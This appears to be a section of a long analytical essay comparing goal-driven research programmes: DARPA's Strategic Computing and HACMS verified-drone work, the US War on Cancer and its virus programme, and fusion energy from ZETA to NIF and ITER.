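Kahn had wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software and then see what they made possible. He thought research was too unpredictable to promise particular machines. According to the Good Science Project, the agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for anything so vague. Cooper got specific applications into the plan, and worry about Japan's rival Fifth Generation computer project helped win support for it.

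In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) give its final cost as $1,000,417,775.68 and conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle, although work on a research vehicle continued at Carnegie Mellon University. The battle-management work produced two useful expert systems for the Navy. Speech recognition and language understanding met or beat their 1983 targets.

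The Pilot's Associate came fairly close. DARPA gave McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million and Lockheed $13.2 million to develop versions of it. In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. The computing for 30 minutes of flight took 180 minutes. The developers had expected the system to be too slow at that stage and were counting on faster computers, which arrived. The Air Force hoped to have the system in aircraft within three years, but nobody finished it.

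Faster computers did not solve the vehicle's problems either. Its vision system could process millions of data points, but researchers found no reliable way to turn them into a coherent picture of the scene. They also could not build a general-purpose expert system that combined all the kinds of reasoning the plan required. The planners had treated an unsolved scientific problem as a matter of reaching a set number of instructions per second. Speed was easy to measure and kept rising, but it was a poor measure of progress towards machine intelligence. According to Roland and Shiman, by 1991 Stephen Squires, who had risen to run the hardware side, was pursuing speed as an end in itself, with a target of a trillion operations per second. DARPA moved the surviving work into a new programme called high performance computing and abandoned the original goal.

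Turnover made things worse. The agency had seven directors during the programme, including one acting director. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had joined to carry out the plan, all left within months of each other in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long.

They doubt that better management would have been enough. They think no plan could have connected the parts of Strategic Computing in advance, because researchers still had to invent them, whereas Apollo's parts were in hand or within reach. The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample, because it built its plutonium works before anyone knew how to make an implosion bomb. But its physicists knew from theory what to measure, and the researchers of 1983 had no comparable theory to predict when a vision program would work.

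### HACMS

HACMS had a narrower objective and better existing work to build on. It relied on formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover every situation the specification describes, including those that testers would be unable to try.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) write in *The HACMS program* that two existing pieces of verified software were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the work. One was CompCert, which translates programs in the C language into machine instructions. The other was seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11.

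DARPA first hired a "red team" of professional hackers to attack ordinary vehicles. Within six weeks they could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. They also took over the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

In the first phase the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors, which attackers commonly exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. They also proved that any valid message the aircraft received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team had the full source code and another six weeks, but failed to break in.

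Real vehicles contain a lot of software that nobody has verified, so the researchers added some in the second phase. The quadcopter now had one computer to control its flight and another to direct the mission and communicate with the ground station. The researchers used seL4 to divide the mission computer into two isolated compartments, with the security-critical code in one and an ordinary camera program in the other. They gave the red team full control of the camera compartment. In a test during flight, the attackers destroyed the camera program but could not escape the compartment or disrupt the flight.

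Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way and flew it 18 months ahead of schedule. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a later attack that also failed, made while the helicopter was in flight with two test pilots on board. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference and invited people to attack it. Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 developers' mailing list that they failed too.

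This is strong evidence for a limited claim. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and its main tests covered remote attacks. Radio jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. A proof's guarantee also depends on its assumptions being true. Researchers who stress-tested C compilers found bugs even in CompCert. One was in a part that nobody had verified, and another was in the hardware description on which the proof relied.

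Even so, HACMS did what it set out to do. AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot* puts the programme's budget at $50 million to $80 million, less than a tenth of what Strategic Computing cost. HACMS's test was much closer to the objective than computing speed had been for Strategic Computing, because letting skilled hackers try to take over a helicopter directly shows whether they can. The researchers did not have to invent the hardest component, since seL4 already existed. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher also stresses that they did not need to rebuild everything, because they could isolate the less important software.

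### AI assurance after HACMS

DARPA has continued this work in a programme called PROVERS, which aims to make formal verification practical for engineers who are not specialists in it. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that one of its teams had run software for an autonomous surveillance mission by several drones on seL4, in a simulation that included the real computer hardware. The team did not modify the mission software but placed it in a secure compartment that controlled everything going in and out. They planned to apply more formal methods in later phases.

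The guarantee covers the compartment, which can keep faulty or hostile mission software away from the rest of the aircraft. It does not show that the software will make good decisions about the mission. DARPA set up another programme, AI Quantified, to look for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. This is harder than verifying seL4, whose designers could specify correct behaviour before they proved anything.

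### Which problems suit the model

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) tried to define what makes the DARPA model distinctive and where to use it. They emphasise its flexible organisation and its programme managers' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. In their view, the model suits research with a practical mission when the technology is at an early stage, where more effort could bring rapid improvement, and the existing system of funders and firms is developing it poorly.

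These conditions are more useful for choosing a field than for predicting success. Machine intelligence in 1983 had a mission and was at an early stage, and industry was unlikely to pay for all the long-term research it needed, but Strategic Computing still missed its goal. The conditions do not require the missing parts to be within reach, and this was the biggest difference between HACMS and Strategic Computing.

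Other governments and departments have copied the model, including Britain with ARIA and the US Department of Energy with ARPA-E. One of the few measured comparisons is a 2020 paper in *Nature Energy*, in which Anna Goldstein and colleagues followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The start-ups later patented more than both rejected applicants and similar clean-technology companies. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the similar companies. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may simply be good at picking inventive companies. Patents also don't measure whether clean energy became cheaper, which was the purpose of the funding.

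### Does a handful of hits make a good agency?

DARPA's reputation depends heavily on the ARPANET and a few other programmes, and the agency has helped to choose which ones people remember. Roland and Shiman observe that its directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list successes for Congress. The agency was similarly wary of their book, which it commissioned and then stopped supporting. An office director reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA fails in perhaps 85% of its attempts, but this is a rough guess, since nobody has scored all its programmes against their original objectives.

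Defenders of the agency reply that it should have a high failure rate. If managers take on only risky projects with large possible benefits, most will fail, but a few successes on the scale of the ARPANET can justify the spending on the rest. They can also point to whole fields that the agency kept going. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the growth of AI research had depended largely on public money, and that most of the federal share came from DARPA and other defence bodies. Even Roland and Shiman, who want Congress to require an independent review after every programme of this size, think Strategic Computing probably spent its money as well as any government research programme.

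This is a reasonable defence of a portfolio, but it is less reassuring for a sponsor who needs one particular result. Suppose each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success. An agency that starts 100 programmes with different aims can expect about 15 successes, and it does not much matter to the agency which ones succeed. A sponsor with a single aim who pays for four rival approaches has a 48% chance of achieving it, and would need 14 approaches to reach about 90%.

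DARPA can also give up on an objective and come back to it later. In 2004 it held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, with a $1 million prize, and no entrant got further than eight miles. It repeated the race the next year, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, more than 20 years after the agency first planned its driverless land vehicle.

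## The War on Cancer

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the expansion of American cancer research that followed the National Cancer Act of 1971. Its promoters took Apollo as their model, and Congress set 1976 as the target date for defeating cancer. Researchers have still not found a general cure. But the US death rate from cancer has fallen by a third since 1991, and research from the period changed how biologists understand the disease. People therefore still disagree about whether the programme failed.

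### How the Act came about

The philanthropist Mary Lasker had wanted a Manhattan Project against cancer since the 1940s. For years she worked through friends in Congress to increase funding for the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research. When growth in medical research budgets slowed in the late 1960s, she and her allies took the cause to the public, as Rettig (1977) recounts in *Cancer Crusade*. In December 1969 they ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." In it, Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, said that the country lacked "only the will and the kind of money and comprehensive planning" that had put a man on the Moon. The advertisement proposed conquering cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976.

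Supporters of the War on Cancer had some grounds for optimism. Before chemotherapy, half of all children with acute leukaemia died within four months. By the early 1970s the median survival in many clinics was three years. But the drugs worked much better against fast-growing blood cancers than against solid tumours, which are far more common.

In 1970 both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution that called the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, at NCI or among scientists called this preposterous. The Senate also appointed a panel, chaired by the investor Benno Schmidt and largely chosen by Lasker. The panel wanted a new cancer agency, a comprehensive national plan, and an annual budget rising from $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for the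 "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon", and in December he signed the Act. Congress kept NCI within the National Institutes of Health, the main federal agency for medical research, but gave it more independence and required a five-year plan.

About 250 scientists in forty panels helped write that plan, which filled seven volumes. NCI's staff stated its goal as developing the means to reduce illness and death from cancer, a much more modest aim than a cure by 1976. According to Rettig, the plan helped explain the programme to Congress, but NCI hardly used it to run the research.

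NCI's appropriation doubled from $379 million in the 1972 fiscal year to $762 million in 1976. The five-year total was about $2.9 billion, compared with slightly more than $2 billion from NCI's founding in 1937 to 1970. The 1976 budget was only a little below the panel's range, so a shortage of funds does not explain why the date passed without a cure.

### Spiegelman's objection

Many scientists thought the campaign was premature. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared an all-out effort to trying to "land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". The quotation is second-hand. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) takes it from a 2013 article, and a blog post by Cook has the same wording.

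NASA's engineers could use Newton's laws to calculate a route to the Moon before they built anything, but cancer researchers in 1971 did not know what changes inside a normal cell made it cancerous, so they could not work out what a cure would have to do. Schmidt later recalled in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible* that scientists thought the campaigners would misuse the money on applied research without the fundamental knowledge to make it productive. Newsweek's *The War Against Cancer* (1971) welcomed the new commitment but cautioned that there was "no cure in sight".

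Spiegelman's comparison is a little too strong, because doctors can sometimes find a treatment without understanding the disease. Researchers found useful leukaemia drugs partly by testing large numbers of chemicals. But discoveries made this way can't be scheduled, and the method had produced little against most solid tumours.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

Seven years before the Act, NCI had already begun its clearest attempt to plan backward from a goal. The idea behind it, that viruses might cause cancer, was much older. In 1911 Peyton Rous reported that he could give healthy chickens cancer by injecting them with material from a chicken tumour, even after passing it through filters too fine for bacteria. Few cancer researchers took much interest until 1953, when others confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a virus could cause leukaemia in mice. Researchers soon found other cancer-causing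 viruses in animals. If viruses also caused cancer in people, a vaccine might prevent it, as vaccines had prevented polio.

NCI started a leukaemia virus programme with $10 million in 1964, added solid tumours in 1967 and merged the two as the Special Virus Cancer Program in 1968. Its official task was to find out whether viruses caused human cancer and, if they did, how to prevent it. In 1969 Robert Huebner and George Todaro, two NCI scientists involved in the programme, proposed that all our cells inherit dormant virus genes, and that chemicals, radiation or ageing cause cancer by switching them on. On this theory, viruses were responsible for most human cancer, including cancers that do not spread between people.

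Carl Baker, who later directed NCI, planned the original programme with two colleagues in three weeks, as he recalled in an interview that The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research, has published. They called their method the convergence technique and adapted it from the charts that engineers used to manage the production of complex systems. Rettig describes the steps:

1. Specify the objectives in detail.
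2. Compare different approaches to each objective and choose the most important.
3. Divide the chosen approaches into elements and work out how these depend on one another.
4. Pick the research projects that matter most, and show on the chart what staff, materials and laboratories they need.

A cancer vaccine required a virus to vaccinate against. To find one, researchers had to grow material from human tumours in cells and animals that were free of other viruses, which required reliable cell lines, antibodies and secure laboratories. Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, writes that many of these supplies were scarce or of poor quality. Cell lines were often contaminated or even mislabelled. The planners were able to address these problems.

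The planners could not schedule the discovery of a human cancer virus, which the vaccine depended on. Robin Scheffler, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the Cancer History Project that the programme was like building a rocket "for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". Engineers' charts normally include completion dates, but research was so uncertain that the planners had to do without tight ones. At a planning meeting in 1962, the virologist Frank Horsfall had warned against suggesting that there was a satisfactory systematic way to discover the unknown.

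Progress was also hard to measure. Researchers could inject a mouse with a virus and see whether the mouse developed cancer, but they could not do this to people, and a virus found in a human tumour might be harmless. By the time Baker left NCI in 1972, scientists had identified more than 200 viruses that caused cancer in animals. In 1996 he could still name only two or three that researchers had shown to cause it in people. The count of animal viruses was therefore a poor guide to how close researchers were to a vaccine.

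### Contracts and the Zinder committee

NCI paid for the programme mainly through contracts. With an ordinary research grant, scientists choose their own question and other scientists judge the proposal. Under a contract, the government specifies the research or materials it wants to buy, so NCI's staff could commission the work on their chart. By the early 1970s the programme was spending $42 million a year on 131 contracts, while NCI spent $7 million on about 100 grants for other virus research.

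Virologists outside the programme complained, and in 1973 NCI's advisory board appointed a committee under Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University to review it. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974) reports its findings. The committee supported the science, thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and did not object to the amount of money. It objected to how NCI was spending it:

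- Most of the people who reviewed contracts also held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committees that reviewed their own work.
- NCI renewed contracts almost automatically, which the committee thought partly explained why some of the research was poor.
- Good scientists outside the programme could not get some of its materials.
- The targets had become less clear since 1964 while the budget grew, so that the programme "seems to have become an end in itself".

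The committee also rejected the analogy with polio because scientists knew too little about how cancer worked to aim for a vaccine. It recommended ending every contract over three years and letting anyone compete for the money. But it wanted NCI to keep producing standard materials and running the large testing programmes, since these were necessary and could never have won ordinary grants.

In its reply, reproduced by the Cancer History Project (1974), NCI denied that the programme had ever expected a quick solution and pointed out that the contracts supported about 2,290 people, who had produced 1,183 publications in a year. Those figures show that the programme was busy, but the committee had complained about quality and direction. NCI did bring in more outside reviewers, and in 1975 a follow-up group generally approved of the changes.

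### What the virus research found

In 1970 Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani at the University of Wisconsin, and David Baltimore at MIT, independently discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Rous's chicken virus and many others like it store their genes as RNA, and biologists had not understood how they could change a cell permanently. The enzyme explained how, because it lets the virus make a DNA copy of its genes, which the virus then inserts into the cell's own DNA. Biologists now call these viruses retroviruses. The virus programme was only partly responsible for the discovery. Temin had an ordinary NCI grant and Baltimore had other funding, but Baltimore's mouse leukaemia virus came from NCI.

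Rous's virus carries a gene that makes cells cancerous. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and colleagues in San Francisco found a close relative of this gene in the DNA of normal birds. The virus's gene was an altered copy of one it had picked up from a bird's cell. Huebner and Todaro had been right that ordinary cells contain genes that can cause cancer, but these were the cell's own genes, not a virus's, and many of them help to control growth. Damage to such a gene can turn it into an oncogene, a gene that drives cancer, without any virus. The virus programme paid for some of this work through a contract with Bishop and Varmus's laboratory, which also had ordinary grants. Scheffler thinks that without NCI's support the link between retroviruses and the genetics of cancer would probably have taken much longer to find.

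The programme's contribution to HIV research was probably larger, though much of the evidence comes from people who worked at NCI. When doctors described the first AIDS cases in 1981, virologists already knew how to grow human retroviruses and detect them by testing for reverse transcriptase. French researchers used that test to find HIV in 1983. Stephen O'Brien, an NCI geneticist quoted by Baker, said that money from the virus programme had made it possible to recognise AIDS as a virus. The first HIV drug, AZT, came from a different part of cancer research. *Moonshot Science*, by Casadevall and Fang, notes that chemists first made it as a possible cancer drug in 1964, when the virus programme had barely started.

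Vaccines against cancer-causing viruses eventually arrived. One protects against hepatitis B, which can cause liver cancer, and another against the papillomaviruses that cause nearly all cervical cancer. Douglas Lowy and John Schiller did important work on the papillomavirus vaccine in NCI's own laboratories, but not until the 1990s, and the vaccine reached the public in 2006. Neither vaccine targets the group of RNA viruses on which the original programme had concentrated.

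### Deaths from cancer

In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith assessed the results in *Progress against Cancer?*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They thought the best single measure was the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers, which removes the effect of an ageing population. The rate had risen between 1950 and 1982, and they concluded that the country was "losing the war against cancer". They wanted more research on prevention and less on treatment.

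NCI could point to better survival after diagnosis, but this measure can improve without anyone living longer. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 regardless of when it is found. He counts as a five-year survivor if a test finds the cancer when he is 63, but not if doctors find it when he is 67. Screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have killed anyone, and those patients count as survivors too. The death rate avoids both problems, so it is a good measure of progress for the whole effort. But it changes too slowly to be useful for managing research, because cancers take decades to develop and new treatments take years to spread.

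The cancer death rate peaked in 1991, five years after Bailar and Smith's article, and had fallen by 34% by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society. Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Cancer statistics, 2026* that the fall prevented 4.8 million deaths. They calculated how many people would have died in each later year if death rates at every age had stayed at their peak, and subtracted the actual number of deaths. Five-year survival also rose, from about half in the mid-1970s to 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. For cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body, it doubled from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35%. Earlier detection cannot easily explain that improvement, so much of it is probably due to better treatment.

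Siegel and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, in that order. In 2024, Katrina Goddard and colleagues at NCI estimated that the three together had prevented about 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. Prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of these and treatment for the rest. The decline in smoking alone accounted for more than half of the total. Treatment's share varied by cancer, and was about three quarters for breast cancer.

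This makes it hard to credit the Act with the whole decline. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and health warnings, taxes and smoking bans contributed a lot to that fall. The cancer programme could have done more to reduce smoking. In November 1973 NCI's advisory board passed a resolution that named cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer and asked for publicity. Four months later The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution.

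### A failure or a slow success?

Henrekson and colleagues count the War on Cancer among failed or overrated missions, although they accept that it led to substantial advances in basic research and treatment. They think policymakers neglected prevention because they were so eager to find a cure. They quote Charles Edwards, a senior federal health official, who wrote in 1975 that the programme rested on a "politically attractive, but scientifically dubious premise" about what money could do. The programme clearly failed to meet the objective that Congress adopted in 1970.

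Its defenders judge it over a longer period. Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, preferred to see the Act as an investment that had produced substantial benefits. His institution is not neutral, since Schmidt had chaired its hospital's board while leading the campaign. But good evidence supports the general point. The gene ABL, for instance, was first found in a mouse leukaemia virus. An altered human version of it drives one form of leukaemia, and the drug imatinib, which blocks the resulting protein, turned that disease from a usually fatal illness into one that most patients can live with for many years. US regulators approved imatinib in 2001, thirty years after the Act.

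Casadevall and Fang think moonshots succeed when scientists already understand the basic science, and that the War on Cancer failed to deliver a cure because scientists did not yet understand the biology of cancer. Later discoveries fit this view, since researchers could design drugs like imatinib only after learning which genes drive cancer. Spiegelman was therefore right about the deadline, but his objection is a weaker argument against the spending, because some of the money paid for research into the missing basic science.

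It is harder to say whether the mission itself helped, or only the money. The Zinder committee was "quite sure" that the virus programme would have achieved much more if NCI had offered the same support competitively to many more laboratories. Nobody can test that claim now. The committee did not think open competition could replace everything the programme did, because someone still had to supply the purified viruses and cell lines, and NCI's planners had done that well.

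## Fusion energy

Fusion energy research aims to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. Governments have funded it since the early 1950s. Since 1955, researchers have known how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long it must hold its heat, so they can measure their progress. The planners of the War on Cancer had no good way to tell how close they were to a cure. Even with this advantage, nobody has built a fusion plant that produces more electricity than it uses.

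### What a reactor needs

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron, which carries off 80% of the energy. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice means heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. The fuel becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei, and no solid container can hold it. In magnetic confinement, magnetic fields keep a thin plasma away from the walls. In inertial confinement, lasers or other beams crush a tiny fuel pellet so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

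In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out, in a secret report, what a useful reactor would require. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, present his argument as an energy budget and extend it to include leaking heat. For a cubic metre of magnetically confined plasma, it runs as follows:

1. Fusion heats the plasma at a rate that grows with the square of the density, n, and also depends on the temperature, T. Only the helium's fifth of the energy counts, because the neutrons escape.
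2. The plasma loses energy as radiation. Below about 50 million degrees this loss exceeds the heating at any density.
3. The plasma also leaks heat. It contains thermal energy of 3nT, and the energy confinement time, τ, is how long it takes to leak that much. The rate of leakage is therefore 3nT ÷ τ.
4. If the helium's heating covers both losses, the plasma ignites, meaning that it stays hot without outside help. Physicists call the conditions for this the Lawson criterion.

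At around 160 million degrees, the fusion rate rises roughly with the square of the temperature. The heating is then proportional to n²T² and the leakage to nT ÷ τ, where n is the plasma's density, T is its temperature and τ is the energy confinement time. Dividing the heating by the leakage gives n × T × τ, the triple product.

Physicists usually give the temperature T in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. At 14 keV, deuterium and tritium need a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV s/m³ for a gain of 1 and 2.9 × 10²¹ to ignite. A gain of 1 means that fusion releases as much energy as the plasma absorbs from outside. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for a third of a second to reach a gain of 1, and for two seconds to ignite.

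### False hopes and leaking heat

*50 Years of Fusion Research* (Meade, 2009) reports that many physicists in the early 1950s expected a quick solution to fusion energy, although the United States spent only $56 million on the problem from 1951 to 1958. By the mid-1950s, they knew that a plasma carrying an electric current tends to kink and break up.

In August 1957 British physicists at Harwell started ZETA, the largest fusion machine of its day. A powerful current heated and squeezed deuterium inside a metal ring. Within weeks each pulse was producing about a million neutrons. Light from the plasma suggested a temperature of up to 5 million degrees, and theory predicted that fusion at that temperature would produce roughly that many neutrons. In January 1958 Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that fusion was the source, and newspapers reported it as fact.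 The American physicist Lyman Spitzer had already calculated that ZETA could not have heated its plasma that much in so short a time.

Basil Rose, who ran another experiment in the same hangar, used a better detector to show that ZETA's neutrons did not come from fusion in a hot plasma. Such neutrons should have no preferred direction, but ZETA's had one, and it reversed when the current was reversed. Electric fields in the unstable plasma were accelerating some of the nuclei, which then produced neutrons in collisions. Cockcroft withdrew the claim in May. Neutrons were a poor measure of progress because a plasma far too cold for a reactor could also produce them.

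Heat also escaped much faster than theory predicted. If collisions alone moved particles across a magnetic field, doubling the field would cut the leakage to a quarter. In many machines, turbulence made the leakage much worse, and doubling the field only halved it, a relationship called Bohm diffusion. Meade describes physicists' understanding of plasma at the time as meagre, so it is hard to blame these early delays on a lack of money.

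In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that electrons in their T-3 machine had reached about 10 million degrees, roughly a hundred times hotter than ZETA's. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine with a much stronger external magnetic field than ZETA's. After ZETA, other physicists were wary of the claim, so the Soviet team invited a British group to check it with a laser method developed from work on ZETA. The British confirmed the temperature in 1969, and laboratories around the world rushed to build tokamaks.

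The figures below come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), which uses the temperatures of the nuclei rather than those of the electrons. The last two rows are projections.

| Machine | Year | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA (Britain) | 1957 | 0.09 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
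| PLT (United States) | 1976 | 1.5 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator C (United States) | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR (United States) | 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC (private, United States) | 2027 | 20 | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| ITER (international) | 2039 | 20 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between T-3 and TFTR, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, the triple product rose about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months. The measure's main weakness is that a high triple product does not guarantee a high gain. TFTR's triple product was above the 4.6 × 10²⁰ that an ideal plasma needs for a gain of 1, but its best gain was 0.27. That threshold holds at 14 keV, and TFTR's plasma was much hotter. A higher temperature cannot make up for low density or a short confinement time. JET, a European tokamak that never matched TFTR's triple product, reached a gain of 0.64 in 1997.

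### The 1976 plan

The 1973 oil crisis gave the US government a reason to speed up fusion research. The fusion budget rose from $57 million in 1974 to $166 million in 1976, according to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's report *Starpower*. In July 1976 the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for reaching a working fusion power station, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*.

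Part of the plan was a clear case of funding backward from the objective, which the planners called "roll-back" planning. They started from a demonstration reactor that companies could develop into commercial ones. They listed 21 things it required and scheduled four levels of test for each, from early experiments to full-scale prototypes. Four of the requirements concerned physics, such as how confinement changes with a machine's size, and the other 17 ranged from superconducting magnets to maintenance and economics. The planners also worked forward from existing machines and thought a successful programme needed both methods.

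They left the choice of speed to politicians and offered five versions of the programme, called Logics.

| Logic | Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary budget | Possibly never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth, limited by funds | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
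| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | 20.1 |

Going faster was slightly cheaper up to Logic IV, because the government would pay the programme's running costs for fewer years. Logic V was more expensive because it required building many more machines.

The dates depended on results as well as budgets. The planners scheduled a review of the tokamak for 1979 and estimated that waiting for more evidence could delay the Logic III reactor from 1998 to 2004. If the results were poor, they would reconsider the approach.

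### Did fusion run late for lack of money?

Supporters of fusion often say that it is late because governments never funded it adequately, and the budgets give them a strong case. In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant. President Carter signed it as the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried it out (Dean, 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). Logic III called for $835 million in 1987, in 1978 dollars. The actual budget that year was about $320 million (Los Angeles Times, 1987, *The Nation*), or less than $200 million in 1978 dollars.

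The United States never built the next large tokamak after TFTR. In 1990 an official panel proposed 2025 as a new date for the demonstration plant, but the government provided neither the budget nor the new machine the panel had assumed. For the 1996 fiscal year Congress cut the fusion budget from $365 million to $244 million, by Dean's figures. It also ordered a major restructuring of the programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* records. Officials then turned the development programme into a science programme and dropped the target date.

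The lack of funding is enough to explain why no plant opened in 1998, since the government never paid for the machines that were supposed to come before it. It does not show that full funding would have produced a plant on time. Dean thinks the tokamak proposed in 1990 would probably have ignited by 2004, but he chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he is hardly neutral, and nobody can test the claim now.

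Better-funded fusion projects have also run late. Dean notes that laser fusion, which the US government supported mainly for weapons research, fared considerably better than magnetic fusion in the budgets of the 1980s and 1990s. Its largest machine, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, was supposed to ignite a pellet around 2010 but didn't until the early 2020s, because the first implosions performed much worse than computer models had predicted. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment thought researchers would need bigger budgets and another 30 years just to find out whether fusion could fulfil its promise. More money would very likely have brought results sooner, but the record gives little reason to trust the 1998 date.

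### The NIF shot of December 2022

On 5 December 2022 NIF became the first laboratory to get more energy from a controlled fusion reaction than it had delivered to the target. Its lasers heated the inner walls of a small metal cylinder until they gave off X-rays. The X-rays blasted away the surface of a fuel capsule inside the cylinder, driving the rest of the capsule inwards. The centre became hot enough to fuse, and the burn spread into the colder fuel around it.

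The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of light, and fusion released 3.15 MJ. The facility drew about 300 MJ from the grid to fire the lasers. The last row of the table assumes that a power station could turn 40% of the fusion energy into electricity.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy to laser light | 3.15 ÷ 2.05 | 154% |
| Laser light to electricity used | 2.05 ÷ 300 | 0.7% |
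| Fusion energy to electricity used | 3.15 ÷ 300 | 1% |
| Possible electricity output to electricity used | 1.26 ÷ 300 | 0.4% |

The shot met a standard set in 1997, when a National Academies review defined ignition in laser fusion as getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in. An earlier NIF shot, in August 2021, had met a different definition because the burn began to spread through the fuel, but it released only about 70% of the energy the lasers put in.

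NIF would have needed to perform more than 200 times better to supply its own power. That comparison is a little unfair, since its designers did not build it as a power station and more efficient lasers exist. A plant might have lasers that turned 10% of their electricity into light, and again convert 40% of the fusion energy into electricity. Each 1 MJ of light would then take 10 MJ of electricity, so the plant would need a gain of 25 to run itself. At a gain of 100, it would generate 40 MJ for each 1 MJ of light and have 30 MJ left to sell. Wurzel and Hsu think that practical laser fusion will probably need a gain of at least 100. NIF's record, from April 2025, is 4.13. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF needs hours between shots.

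Total energy released can also mislead. In 2023 JET produced 69 MJ in a single experiment, about 22 times as much as the famous NIF shot, but its gain was only 0.37.

### ITER and the other machines in late 2026

ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, is the largest fusion project. It grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. It aims to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into the plasma, but it will not generate electricity. The United States left in 1998 and later rejoined. When the seven partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first plasma to come in 2016.

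In 2016 ITER's managers moved the first plasma to 2025 and the use of deuterium and tritium to 2035. In 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation to 2039. Repairs to faulty parts, including cracked cooling pipes, caused some of the latest delay. The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that the European Union's share of the cost alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (cited in Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). The early and recent cost figures do not cover exactly the same things, but the increase is very large.

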